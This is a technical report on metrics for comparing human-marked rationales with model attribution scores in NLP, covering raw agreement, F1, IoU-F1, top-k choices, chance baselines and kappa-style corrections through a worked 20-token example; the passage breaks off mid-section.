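# Measuring agreement between human rationales and model attributions

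## Human rationales, model attributions and what their agreement is meant to show

A text classifier assigns a label to text, such as "positive" for a review, "hate speech" for a post, or "contradiction" for a pair of sentences. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and nobody can see why a network chose a label by looking at its millions of weights. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain such systems, have built many methods that score each input word by how much it contributed to the prediction. People can also explain a label by marking the words that justify it. Many papers compare these marked words with the scores and report how well they agree.

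A human rationale consists of the words a person marks, and an attribution consists of the scores a method assigns. Both apply to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some researchers measure the agreement between the two to judge the attribution method, while others use the same number to judge whether the model reaches its labels for sensible reasons.

### How people mark reasons

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations in *Teach Me to Explain*. The relevant kind here is the highlight, where an annotator sees a text with its label and marks the words, phrases or sentences that explain the label, so every token is either marked or unmarked. Most annotators are crowd workers, though some datasets use students, domain experts or the researchers themselves. Language models generated some recent rationales. *Learning to Explain* (2026) used such rationales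 for two of its three datasets and had two people check a subset of them.

Some datasets ask annotators to mark words that support the label, while others ask for words that are essential or merely useful. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that the wording changes what people mark. The most important difference is whether annotators mark all the evidence for the label or only enough to justify it. Suppose a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to "waste any more words on it". The first phrase is a sufficient rationale because a reader could infer the negative label from it alone. A comprehensive rationale also includes the second phrase. If the model's attribution highlights "waste", that counts as a miss against the sufficient rationale but a hit against the comprehensive one. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put seven rationale datasets into one format in the *ERASER*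 benchmark, and collected new comprehensive rationales for several datasets whose original annotators had not marked all the evidence.

The widely used dataset e-SNLI shows how much annotation rules can affect which words people mark. Its task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to highlight the words they considered essential for the label and then to write an explanation using those words. For a contradiction, such as an adult who "holds a stick" in the premise and walks away "empty-handed" in the hypothesis, workers had to mark at least one word in each sentence. For a neutral pair, they could mark words only in the hypothesis. An attribution method that puts its weight on the premise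 of a neutral pair therefore cannot match the human marks, even if the model did rely on the premise.

Camburu and colleagues collected one annotation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. Annotators often mark different words. According to *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the standard practice is to merge their marks by majority into a single yes-or-no mask.

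### How attribution methods score words

Gradient methods calculate how much the model's output would change if the numbers that represent a token changed slightly. Perturbation methods change or hide parts of the input and record what happens to the output. LIME fits a simple model to the results and uses that model's weights as scores, while SHAP averages each token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens. Attention methods use the weights that the network applies when it combines information from different tokens.

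These outputs take different forms. LIME and SHAP give each word a signed number. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fake-news detector for which LIME lists words with weights that show how much each word raises or lowers the probability of "fake". Attention weights are never negative. Many gradient methods initially produce several numbers per token, because the network represents each token as a long list of numbers (an embedding) and the method scores every entry. Researchers then have to combine those scores into one.

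### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could infer from sensible-looking highlights that the answer was correct, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works.

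Agreement between model attributions and human rationales measures plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues state that such agreement does not establish that the model relied on the words the annotator marked. The annotator has never seen the model and is explaining the label rather than how the model computed its output.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) gives two reasons to measure agreement between human rationales and model attributions. Strong overlap is a good sign that a method has selected something sensible, and for some uses resemblance to human rationales is desirable in itself, even where the explanation departs from the network's actual reasoning. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, have a more ambitious aim, which is to measure how often a model decides "for the right reasons". They tested the idea on images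 of handwritten digits with a small coloured square in one corner. They trained one model on images where the colour gave the digit away and another on images where the colour was random. Both models scored above 98% accuracy on test images with the giveaway colour, but the most important pixel fell on the digit in 69.9% of images for the model trained on random colours and in only 4.8% for the other.

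That is a real success, and accuracy on those images would have missed the problem. It does lean on an assumption, though. The low score exposes a bad model only if the attribution method is faithful. If the method were poor, a perfectly good model could get the same low score. Bang and colleagues had built the flaw themselves and could confirm it by removing the colour cue, which most people with an agreement score in hand cannot do. (How much plausibility is worth when faithfulness is unknown remains in dispute.)

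### Agreement, association, reliability and validity

Four terms from the statistics of measurement tend to be confused here. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) reports that even specialists in health and education still use "reliability" and "agreement" interchangeably.

Agreement is the degree to which two sets of ratings are identical. If two annotators both mark only "holds" and "empty-handed", they agree completely.

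Association is the degree to which two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Stolarova, Wolf and colleagues (2014), in *How to assess and compare inter-rater reliability, agreement and correlation of ratings*, studied adults who estimated toddlers' vocabularies. They point out that two groups' ratings can differ by a constant amount and still correlate perfectly. If a mother counts 100, 150 and 200 words for three children and a father counts 120, 170 and 220, the correlation is 1, but the parents disagree on every child. Similarly, if one attribution method always returns half the score of another, the two are perfectly associated but their values do not agree.

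Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent measurements of the same thing give the same result. LIME alters the text at random, so a simple test is whether two runs on the same sentence rank the same words highest. Pittelkow and colleagues define reliability more technically, as a measurement's ability to distinguish between the things it measures. Measurements can agree closely without being reliable in this sense. If every child in a group knows about 200 words, two raters whose counts differ by five words agree closely but cannot reliably tell which child knows more.

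A measurement is valid if it captures what people use it to show. A rule that gives every noun, verb and adjective a high score and every other word a low one is perfectly reliable, since it returns the same answer every time. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that a large part of the words e-SNLI annotators highlighted are verbs, nouns and adjectives, so the rule would also agree fairly well with them. But its scores are worthless as evidence of what a particular model used, because they don't depend on any model.

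### Choices made before any score

In this report's running example, a person has marked 4 of the 20 tokens in a text. An attribution method scores all 20, and the marked tokens rank 1st, 3rd, 7th and 12th. Those ranks depend both on the model and on several decisions that papers often mention only in a line in an appendix.

Language models split many words into fragments, while people mark whole words, so researchers must combine the fragments' scores to compare the two. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds them up, which preserves the property that SHAP values sum to the model's output. Another rule takes the highest fragment score. If "unbelievable" splits into three fragments that score 0.1 each, and "film" stays whole and scores 0.2, addition gives "unbelievable" 0.3 and ranks it above "film", while the maximum rule gives it 0.1 and ranks it below. Addition therefore tends to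 favour long and rare words, and it lets positive and negative fragment scores cancel. If researchers leave the fragments separate, a marked word split into three counts three times.

A perturbation method can avoid the problem by hiding whole words. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that perturbing whole words gave much more reliable results than combining the scores of smaller slices of sound. Text models may behave differently, but the finding is a reason not to assume that errors in the scores of small units will average out when the scores are added.

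How an attribution's sign is handled can matter more than which attribution method is used. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared two ways of reducing a token's many embedding scores to one. The mean keeps the sign, so entries of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel to zero. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, discards the sign and gives about 0.42 for the same entries. Zaman and Belinkov then measured agreement with e-SNLI highlights by mean average precision, which rises towards 1 as the highlighted words move up the ranking.

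| Method | Mean (sign kept) | L2 norm (sign dropped) |
|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.395 | 0.651 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.413 | 0.653 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.473 | 0.633 |
| Saliency | 0.653 | 0.653 |

All four are gradient methods. Saliency takes absolute values before any averaging, so it has no signs to lose and its score does not change. Changing one line of code moves Input × Gradient from below LIME (0.407) to well above occlusion (0.547), which hides one part of the input at a time. The case is less clear for methods that give one signed number per word. Annotators mark words that support the label, which is a reason to keep the sign and rank words that count against the label at the bottom.

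Models add special tokens to the text, for instance to show where it starts. No annotator could have marked these tokens, but they can receive much of the attribution. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a chat model's answers to 120 questions. The tokens of the chat template received 36% of the total attribution, much of it on the start token, while the question received only 25%. A classifier adds far fewer special tokens, but even two can lower the measured agreement. If a start and an end marker outrank every word in the running example, the tokens the annotator marked drop to 3rd, 5th, 9th and 14th, and the top 4 contains one of them instead of two.

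Removing punctuation can instead raise the measured agreement. Suppose the unmarked tokens ranked 2nd, 4th and 5th are commas. Without them, the marked tokens rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 9th, so the top 4 contains three marked tokens, up from two.

Nguyen also found that the ranking of words in the prompt depends on which quantity is attributed. For the same model, method and output, attributing a token's raw score (its logit) and attributing the log of its probability gave rankings with a correlation of only 0.57.

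Many agreement scores compare the human's yes-or-no marks with a set of tokens selected using the model's attribution scores. The usual selection is the top-k, the k tokens with the highest scores. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists earlier papers that set k to 1, 2, 6 or 11, and one that took every token scoring above 0.1. A fixed threshold like 0.1 selects fewer tokens in long sentences, where individual scores tend to be smaller. Bang and colleagues instead set the threshold at one standard deviation above the mean. Kamp and colleagues propose selecting local peaks, which are tokens that score above both their neighbours and the sentence average. This selects 4.5 tokens on average for one version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients.

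In the running example, the top 1 token is marked, the top 4 include two marked tokens, the top 7 include three, and the top 12 include all four. Kamp and colleagues found that agreement generally rises as k approaches the length of the sentence. This rise doesn't show that a method is better, because selecting every token always includes all the marked ones. Setting k to the number of tokens the person marked, here 4, at least prevents a method from increasing its agreement by selecting more tokens.

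### Few marks and a long tail

Two features of the data cause most of the problems with agreement scores. The first is that people mark few tokens. Kamp and colleagues report that e-SNLI items average 21 tokens, with a range from 5 to 113, and that an average of 4 are highlighted. The prevalence, or share of tokens marked, is therefore about 19%. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* gives a similar figure, 18% of words. DeYoung and colleagues report an average of 16 tokens per e-SNLI item, not 21, so papers that report prevalence should state what they counted.

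The other feature is that a few tokens usually get most of the attribution score, while the rest score near zero. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with an invented seven-word film review in which "great" scores 1.00 and the other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06. Muscato and colleagues measured concentration in real models with the Gini index, which is 0 when all tokens score the same and 1 when a single token has the whole score. For English hate-speech models, the index ranged from about 0.5 to 0.97. For Portuguese ones, it was 0.97 or more under one training method and between roughly 0 and 0.16 under another. Although these models are not typical, because they were trained on human rationales, they show that concentration is common but not guaranteed.

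Rank means very little in a long tail, where scores are nearly equal. The marked token in 12th place in the running example may trail the token in 8th by a thousandth of a point, and a trivial change could swap them. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) shows a sentence for which several methods produce similar-looking heatmaps, yet the average rank correlation between the methods is only 0.01.

### Raw agreement on the running example

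With k set to 4, every token in the running example falls into one of four cells.

| | In the model's top 4 | Not in the top 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the human | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Not marked by the human | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The most obvious score is raw agreement, the share of tokens that the human rationale and the model attribution both include or both leave out. Of the 20 tokens, both include 2 and both leave out 14, so raw agreement is (2 + 14) / 20 = 0.80.

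A model that selects no tokens also scores 0.80, because it misses the 4 marked tokens but matches the human on the 16 unmarked ones (16 / 20). This empty explanation does as well as one that found half of the human's words and ranked one of them first. It does better than a top 4 with only one marked token, which scores 0.70. A top 4 with no marked tokens still scores 0.60.

In general, selecting no tokens gives a raw agreement of one minus the prevalence, which is 0.81 for an e-SNLI item with 4 of 21 tokens marked. The problem is worse in longer texts. If the human and the model each choose 4 tokens out of 100 and share 2, raw agreement is 0.96. Pre-processing also affects raw agreement. Adding five punctuation marks that neither side chooses to the running example raises it from 0.80 to 0.84, although the human and the model have chosen the same words as before.

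## Measuring overlap between marked words and top-ranked words

Raw agreement rewards an empty explanation because it counts the tokens that both the human and the model leave out. Overlap scores use only the tokens that the human marked or the model selected, so they ignore the 14 tokens in the running example that neither chose. In 2026, Muscato and colleagues still described two overlap scores, token F1 and IoU-F1, as the standard measures of plausibility.

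### Precision, recall, F1 and IoU

Precision is the share of the model's selected tokens that the human marked. Recall is the share of the human's marked tokens that the model selected. In the running example, the model's top 4 tokens include two of the four marked tokens, so precision and recall are both 2/4.

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. It simplifies to a formula that needs only counts:

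F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (selected tokens + marked tokens)

In the running example, F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.50. Precision, recall and F1 are equal whenever k equals the number of marked tokens.

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of tokens both sides chose by the number at least one side chose. The human and the model together chose six different tokens, two of which they shared, so IoU is 2/6 = 0.33. For any single text, IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1), so an IoU of 0.33 in one paper and an F1 of 0.50 in another may describe the same overlap.

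Precision and recall are worth reporting even when F1 is the main metric, because recall divided by precision gives the ratio of selected tokens to marked tokens. *Learning to Explain* had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet highlight the important words in film reviews and compared its choices with human marks. Precision was 0.58 and recall was 0.77, so the model highlighted about a third more words than people did, which the F1 of 0.66 doesn't show.

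Researchers can get one F1 for a whole dataset by averaging the F1 scores of the individual texts, or by adding up the counts from all texts and calculating F1 once, as *Learning to Explain* does. Suppose a dataset contains the running example and a long text where each side chooses 20 tokens and 18 of them match. The average of the two F1 scores is (0.50 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.70. The pooled counts give 2 × 20 / (24 + 24) = 0.83, because the long text contributes most of the tokens.

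### IoU-F1 and the jump at 0.5

DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark counts a predicted rationale as a match if its IoU with a human one is more than 0.5, and calculates an F1 score, called IoU-F1, from the matches. They thought requiring an exact match would be too harsh, since one extra word rarely changes the meaning.

*ClaimDiff* (2022), a dataset of claims on contentious issues, applies the rule to the whole rationale at once. The running example then gets an IoU-F1 of 0, because its IoU of 0.33 is below the threshold. If the top 4 had contained three marked tokens instead of two, IoU would be 3/5 = 0.60 and IoU-F1 would be 1, while token F1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

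It also matters whether the threshold is "more than 0.5" or "at least 0.5". If a person marks three tokens and the three top-ranked tokens include two of them, IoU is 2/4, or exactly 0.5. That text fails under ERASER, which requires more than 0.5, but passes in a program that requires at least 0.5. Such ties are common when rationales are short.

A threshold can also give different scores to two methods with the same average overlap. Suppose the human and each method always choose four tokens. Method A shares two tokens with the human in every text. Method B shares three in half the texts and one in the other half. Both have an average token F1 of 0.50, but IoU-F1 is 0 for A and 0.50 for B.

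Published results contain gaps of this size. Muscato and colleagues trained two versions of a hate-speech model, one using the words that most annotators had marked and the other using the words that any annotator had marked. The two versions had similar token F1 (0.50 and 0.53) but very different IoU-F1 (0.14 and 0.50). The two metrics can even rank a pair of models in opposite orders. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected about 20,000 social media posts, with human rationales for those labelled hateful or offensive. In its results, the attention weights of BERT, a widely used language model, scored higher than those of a smaller recurrent network on token F1 (0.497 against 0.369) but lower on IoU-F1 (0.130 against 0.167).

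The threshold may not be the whole explanation, because IoU-F1 also depends on whether researchers compare whole rationales or spans, which are unbroken runs of chosen words. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* compares spans and counts a human span as found if some predicted span has an IoU above 0.5 with it. Suppose the four marked tokens in the running example are separate words, as are the model's four selections. Each of the two shared words is then a perfectly matched span, and IoU-F1 is 0.50. If the four marked tokens instead form a single phrase, the token overlap is the same, but a predicted span can cover at most two of the phrase's four words. Its IoU is then at most 2/4, which does not exceed the threshold, so IoU-F1 is 0.

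Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use the name IoU-F1 for a score with no threshold. They find the best IoU for every predicted span and every human span, average each group, and combine the two averages as if they were precision and recall. This removes the jump at the threshold but still rewards unbroken selections. On film reviews, with k set to the number of words humans marked, Integrated Gradients reached a token F1 of 0.37 but an IoU-F1 of only 0.009, because its top words are scattered through the text. Brinner and Zarrieß's own model, which they designed to select long spans, scored higher than a model trained directly on human rationales on IoU-F1 (0.195 against 0.169) but lower on token F1 (0.544 against 0.626).

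When people and models both select whole sentences, the choice between token F1 and IoU-F1 hardly matters. On a fact-checking dataset of that kind, DeYoung and colleagues' strongest model had a token F1 of 0.81 and an IoU-F1 of 0.84. For attributions, which score tokens individually, token F1 is the safer choice. Researchers who report IoU-F1 should specify whether they compare spans or whole rationales and how they treat an IoU of exactly 0.5.

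### How much overlap chance produces

An F1 of 0.50 is hard to interpret without knowing what an unrelated selection would score. If the model's top 4 were drawn at random from the 20 tokens, there would be C(20, 4) = 4,845 equally likely selections. A selection that shares exactly x tokens with the human's contains x of the 4 marked tokens and 4 − x of the 16 unmarked ones, and there are C(4, x) × C(16, 4 − x) such selections. Dividing this count by 4,845 gives the probability of sharing exactly x tokens, which follows the hypergeometric distribution.

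| Shared tokens | Ways | Probability | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,820 | 37.6% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2,240 | 46.2% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 720 | 14.9% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 64 | 1.3% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a human marks m of a text's n tokens and the model selects k at random, the expected overlap is km/n. Here that is 4 × 4 / 20 = 0.8 tokens, which gives an expected F1 of 0.20 and an expected IoU of 0.12. The expected IoU-F1, which compares whole rationales, is 0.01.

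Two or more shared tokens occur by chance in about 16% of such texts. The running example, taken alone, is therefore weak evidence that the attribution has anything to do with the human's reasons. An average overlap of two tokens across 100 such texts would be overwhelming evidence against random selection, because the chance average is 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.07. (Beating random tokens is a low bar, though, and a later section sets harder ones.)

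When k equals the number of marked tokens, the expected F1 of a random selection is the proportion of tokens that are marked, m/n. Consistent with this, Brinner and Zarrieß's random baseline had an F1 of 0.222 on scientific abstracts where people had marked about 22% of the tokens. LIME scored 0.273 on the same texts, only 0.051 higher than random selection.

A given F1 is much easier to reach by chance in a short text than in a long one. If four tokens are marked, four are top-ranked, and two are in both sets, F1 is 0.50 whatever the text length. Random selection of four tokens does at least that well 55% of the time in a 10-token text, 16% in a 20-token text, and 0.7% in a 100-token text. Pre-processing can also change the chance level. Adding five punctuation marks that are neither marked nor top-ranked to the running example leaves F1 at 0.50 but lowers the random score from 0.20 to 0.16.

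An empty selection, which got a raw agreement of 0.80, has an F1 of 0. However, selecting every token is a trivial way to raise F1. Selecting all 20 tokens gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 4/20, so F1 is 2 × 4 / (20 + 4) = 0.33, well above the expected 0.20 for a random top 4. This happens because the expected F1 of a random selection keeps rising with k, as the last column of this table shows for the running example.

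| k | Shared tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 | Random F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The attribution's F1 is 0.50 at both k = 4 and k = 12, but this is 0.30 above the score for random selection at k = 4 and only 0.20 above it at k = 12. Subtracting the random score is a crude correction. The next section covers better ones, including kappa.

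Researchers can end up selecting every word by accident. *Learning to Explain* introduces ExpNet, a small network trained on human rationales to turn attention weights into token scores, and compares it with a dozen other attribution methods. One of the test sets, CoLA, consists of short ungrammatical sentences. For the other methods, k was 15, which the paper gives as the average length of a rationale in that dataset, so they selected every token in sentences with fewer than 15. Five of these methods had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of about 0.215, which is what selecting every word produces. Their F1 was about 0.35, and all the other methods compared with ExpNet scored between 0.32 and 0.36.

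ExpNet, which used its own cut-off, scored 0.47. The paper describes this as a 31% improvement over the best rival, but the comparison is with highlighting nearly the whole sentence. These F1 scores don't measure how well the rivals ranked the words, because the selection discarded the ranking. The precision also implies that people marked at most about three words per test sentence, so 15 cannot be the average rationale length in the test set. *LIME-LLM* (2026), which presents a variant of LIME that uses a language model to write fluent variations of the text, lists the same average of 15 for CoLA.

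### Top-k measures for comparing two attributions

Researchers also use overlap to compare one attribution method with another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about when they would say two explanations disagree. Twenty-one described the set of top features as the most critical information, and participants typically looked at the top 5 to 10. Almost all said the raw scores of different methods are not comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures, four of which use the top k features (tokens, in the case of text).

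| Measure | What counts as a hit | Chance value | For n = 20, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Token is in both top-k sets | k/n | 0.20 |
| Rank agreement | Token is in both sets at the same rank | 1/n | 0.05 |
| Sign agreement | Token is in both sets with the same sign | k/2n if signs are coin flips | 0.10 |
| Signed rank agreement | Token is in both sets with the same rank and sign | 1/2n if signs are coin flips | 0.025 |

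Each measure divides the number of hits by k. The token ranked 1st in one attribution has a 1 in 20 chance of being ranked 1st in an unrelated one. The same is true of 2nd, 3rd and 4th place, so rank agreement by chance averages 1/20.

Only feature agreement can be applied to human rationales, because a yes-or-no mark has no rank or sign. In that setting, it is identical to precision. If most scores in both attributions are positive, the chance value of sign agreement is closer to 0.20 than to 0.10. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) summarises sign agreement in words as the number of top-k features with the same sign in both explanations. Code written from this description alone might omit the requirement that a token be in both top-k sets, and unrelated attributions would then score about 0.50.

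These chance values affect how to interpret some of Krishna and colleagues' results. They compared methods on COMPAS, a dataset on defendants' risk of reoffending that has only seven features. With k set to 5, two random explanations have an expected feature agreement of 5/7, or about 0.71. Two sets of five out of seven features must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.60. They found higher values for feature agreement than for most of the other measures, which one would expect even if the methods were unrelated.

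Krishna and colleagues also found lower rank agreement on a credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS, and suggest that the larger number of possible rankings may be one reason. Chance agreement supports this, since it is 1/7 = 0.14 on COMPAS and 1/20 = 0.05 on the credit dataset. For news articles, k was 11, a quarter of the average text length, and most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, which they call severe disagreement. But chance agreement in a 44-word text is only 0.02, so two methods that score 0.08 disagree about most ranks but still agree far more than unrelated methods would.

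### Agreement@k and local peaks

In 2023, Kamp and colleagues examined how the choice of k affects agreement between methods and with human rationales. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on e-SNLI ten times from different random starting points and kept the version whose attributions differed least from the others. They then applied six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, and a variant of each gradient method that multiplies the gradient by the input.

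Agreement@k is a new score for measuring overlap. A token's relevance is the share of methods that include it in their top k, and agreement@k is the average relevance of the tokens that at least one method selected. Like F1, it ignores tokens that no method selected.

For two selections, agreement@k is IoU on a different scale. Shared tokens have a relevance of 1, and tokens that only one side chose have a relevance of 1/2. If the two sides in the running example were two methods, two tokens would score 1 and four would score 1/2, which averages to 4/6 = 0.67. In general:

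agreement@k = (1 + IoU) / 2

Two methods that share no tokens therefore score 0.50. In a 21-token text, the average length in Kamp and colleagues' data, two random selections at k = 4 have an expected score of 0.56. An agreement@k of 0.60 for two methods corresponds to an IoU of 0.20, and readers should make this conversion before deciding whether the score is high. With six methods the lowest possible score is 1/6, so a score for six methods cannot be compared with one for two.

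Agreement depended heavily on k. LIME and SHAP agreed most with each other, especially when k was small. Pairs that included Integrated Gradients or gradient × input agreed least, though the gap narrowed as k grew. Some of this narrowing is automatic, because larger selections overlap more even when they are random. Two random selections of 10 tokens out of 21 score about 0.66, and at k = 21 every pair scores 1.

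Kamp and colleagues proposed dynamic k, which selects local peaks, the tokens that score higher than their neighbours, instead of a set number of tokens. Dynamic k raised the agreement of gradient × input with the other methods by 0.10 compared with a fixed k of 1. Compared with a fixed k of 4, the average number of tokens people marked, the gain was 0.02 for gradient × input and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. There was no gain over a fixed k above 5.

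Selecting more tokens could by itself explain the gain over k = 4. Two random selections of four tokens out of 21 have an expected agreement@k of 0.56. For random selections of seven and five tokens, roughly the numbers of peaks for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the expected value is 0.59, and this increase is larger than the improvement from dynamic k. There is strong evidence that k matters, but much weaker evidence that peaks make methods agree better beyond the effect of selecting more tokens.

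### Choosing k

The value of k most favourable to an attribution method is the number of tokens the human marked in that text. Brinner and Zarrieß use it for one version of their F1. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, a random ranking's expected score equals the prevalence of marked tokens, and a perfect ranking scores 1.00. But this choice uses part of the human answer, the number of marked tokens, to make the model's selection. If a person marks 18 of 20 tokens, a random ranking with k = 18 has an expected F1 of 0.90.

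The leak does little harm when every method in a comparison gets the same k, but it makes the comparison unfair when one method has to determine the length itself. For instance, a language model that highlights words directly must also determine how many to highlight, so it would be unfair to compare its F1 with that of an attribution method that was given the right number.

Using the dataset's average leaks only one number across all texts, and nothing from the test texts if researchers calculate it on the training data. DeYoung and colleagues introduced this rule for their tests of faithfulness, and the toolkit *ferret* (2022) applies it to plausibility. Its weakness is that the number of marked tokens varies widely between texts. Suppose a person marks one token in one text and seven in another, so the average is four. If an attribution ranks every marked token at the top, its four highest-ranked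 tokens give an F1 of 0.40 on the first text and 0.73 on the second. A perfect ranking therefore averages only 0.56.

Even the average can be uncertain. Mathew and colleagues selected the top 5 tokens in each hate-speech post because people had marked an average of about 5.5 of 23 tokens. *Learning to Explain* uses k = 9 for the same dataset. For an average post with 5.5 marked tokens, that change alone raises the F1 of a random selection from 0.22 to 0.29.

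Rules also differ on which tokens are eligible. *ferret* takes only tokens with a positive influence on the label, so it may select fewer than k. Krishna and colleagues rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the sign, so their selection can include words that count against the label. Ignoring the sign makes sense for comparing two methods, but it suits human rationales poorly because annotators mark the words that support the label.

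Local peaks are found without human marks, so no information from the marks leaks into the selection. They suit rationales made of isolated key words but are limited for phrases, because two adjacent tokens cannot both be peaks. If the four marked tokens in the running example form one phrase, at most two of them can be peaks, so recall cannot exceed 0.50. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to group words into phrases and that peaks may miss this.

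With a score threshold, the number of tokens selected depends on how the attribution weight is distributed. If one word has nearly all the weight, the threshold selects only that word. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared thresholds with top-k selection in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*. They trained hate-speech classifiers to match human rationales, using a different attribution method for each, and tried seven values of k from 3 to 25 and six thresholds from 0.001 to 0.5. On the English posts, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had similar token F1 with top-k selection (0.39 and 0.38) but not with thresholds (0.44 and 0.35). On posts that mix Hindi and English, LIME scored 0.45 with top-k selection and 0.34 with thresholds.

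These differences arise partly because the same threshold affects each method differently. Qureshi and colleagues scaled the scores of each text to add up to 1, so no more than one token can exceed 0.5. In a 20-token text with perfectly even scores, each token scores exactly 0.05, so at a threshold of 0.05 a tiny change in the scores decides whether a token is selected. A method that concentrates its scores will select fewer tokens than one that spreads them, even if both rank the words identically.

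If researchers try many values of k or many thresholds and report the best result on the test texts, information from the human marks again leaks into the score. In the running example, the best k is 3, with an F1 of 0.57, but finding that value requires looking at the human marks. A random ranking also benefits, because its best F1 can never be below 0.33 if k = 20 is among the options. Researchers who tune k or a threshold should do so on separate texts and then keep the value fixed.

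Brinner and Zarrieß also report an F1 that avoids choosing a single k by averaging over 19 selections, from the top 5% of tokens to the top 95%. In a 20-token text, these are k = 1 to k = 19. The running example then scores 0.44 and a random ranking 0.26. A perfect ranking scores only 0.58, because most of the selections are much longer than the four-token rationale. The averaged score doesn't use the human count to set k, but it leaves only a narrow range between random and perfect rankings. On the scientific abstracts, Brinner and Zarrieß's model beat random selection by 0.19 when k matched the human count and by 0.11 on the averaged score.

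The right rule for choosing k depends on what the overlap score is for. Setting k to the number of words humans marked in each text is the cleanest choice for comparing how well several attribution methods rank words in the same texts, provided the paper discloses it. Judging the highlights a user would see requires a rule that works without human marks, such as an average from the training texts, a threshold fixed in advance or local peaks.

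## Correcting overlap for chance

Subtracting a random selection's F1 from an attribution's F1 leaves a score whose maximum depends on how much the human marked. A perfect match in the running example would score 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80. In a text where the human marked half the tokens, a perfect match would score only 0.50. Statisticians who study agreement between raters deal with this by dividing by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

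corrected score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A perfect match now scores 1, and a result no better than chance scores 0. Many well-known agreement coefficients have this form and differ only in how they calculate chance agreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that chance agreement is not observed in the data. It follows from a model of how two unrelated sides would choose, and there are several such models.

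### Five chance terms

In the running example, observed agreement is the raw agreement of 0.80. Let h be the share of tokens the human marked, s the share the model selected, and p their average. All three are 0.20 here.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Value here | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | hs + (1 − h)(1 − s) | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| Scott's pi | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | as for pi, with a small-sample correction | 0.67 | 0.39 |
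| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | 0.32 | 0.71 |

Cohen's kappa (1960) corrects for the agreement expected if the human and the model selected tokens independently, each at their own observed rate. Suppose each selects 20% of the tokens, and they agree on 80% of all tokens, including those both leave out. By chance, both would select a given token with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, and both would leave it out with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The expected agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

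Scott's pi uses the average share for both sides, as if both selected tokens at the same rate. It equals kappa whenever both sides choose the same number of tokens. If the model selects its top 12 tokens instead of its top 4, kappa is 0.29 but pi is only 0.17, because pi counts the difference in the number of tokens chosen as disagreement.

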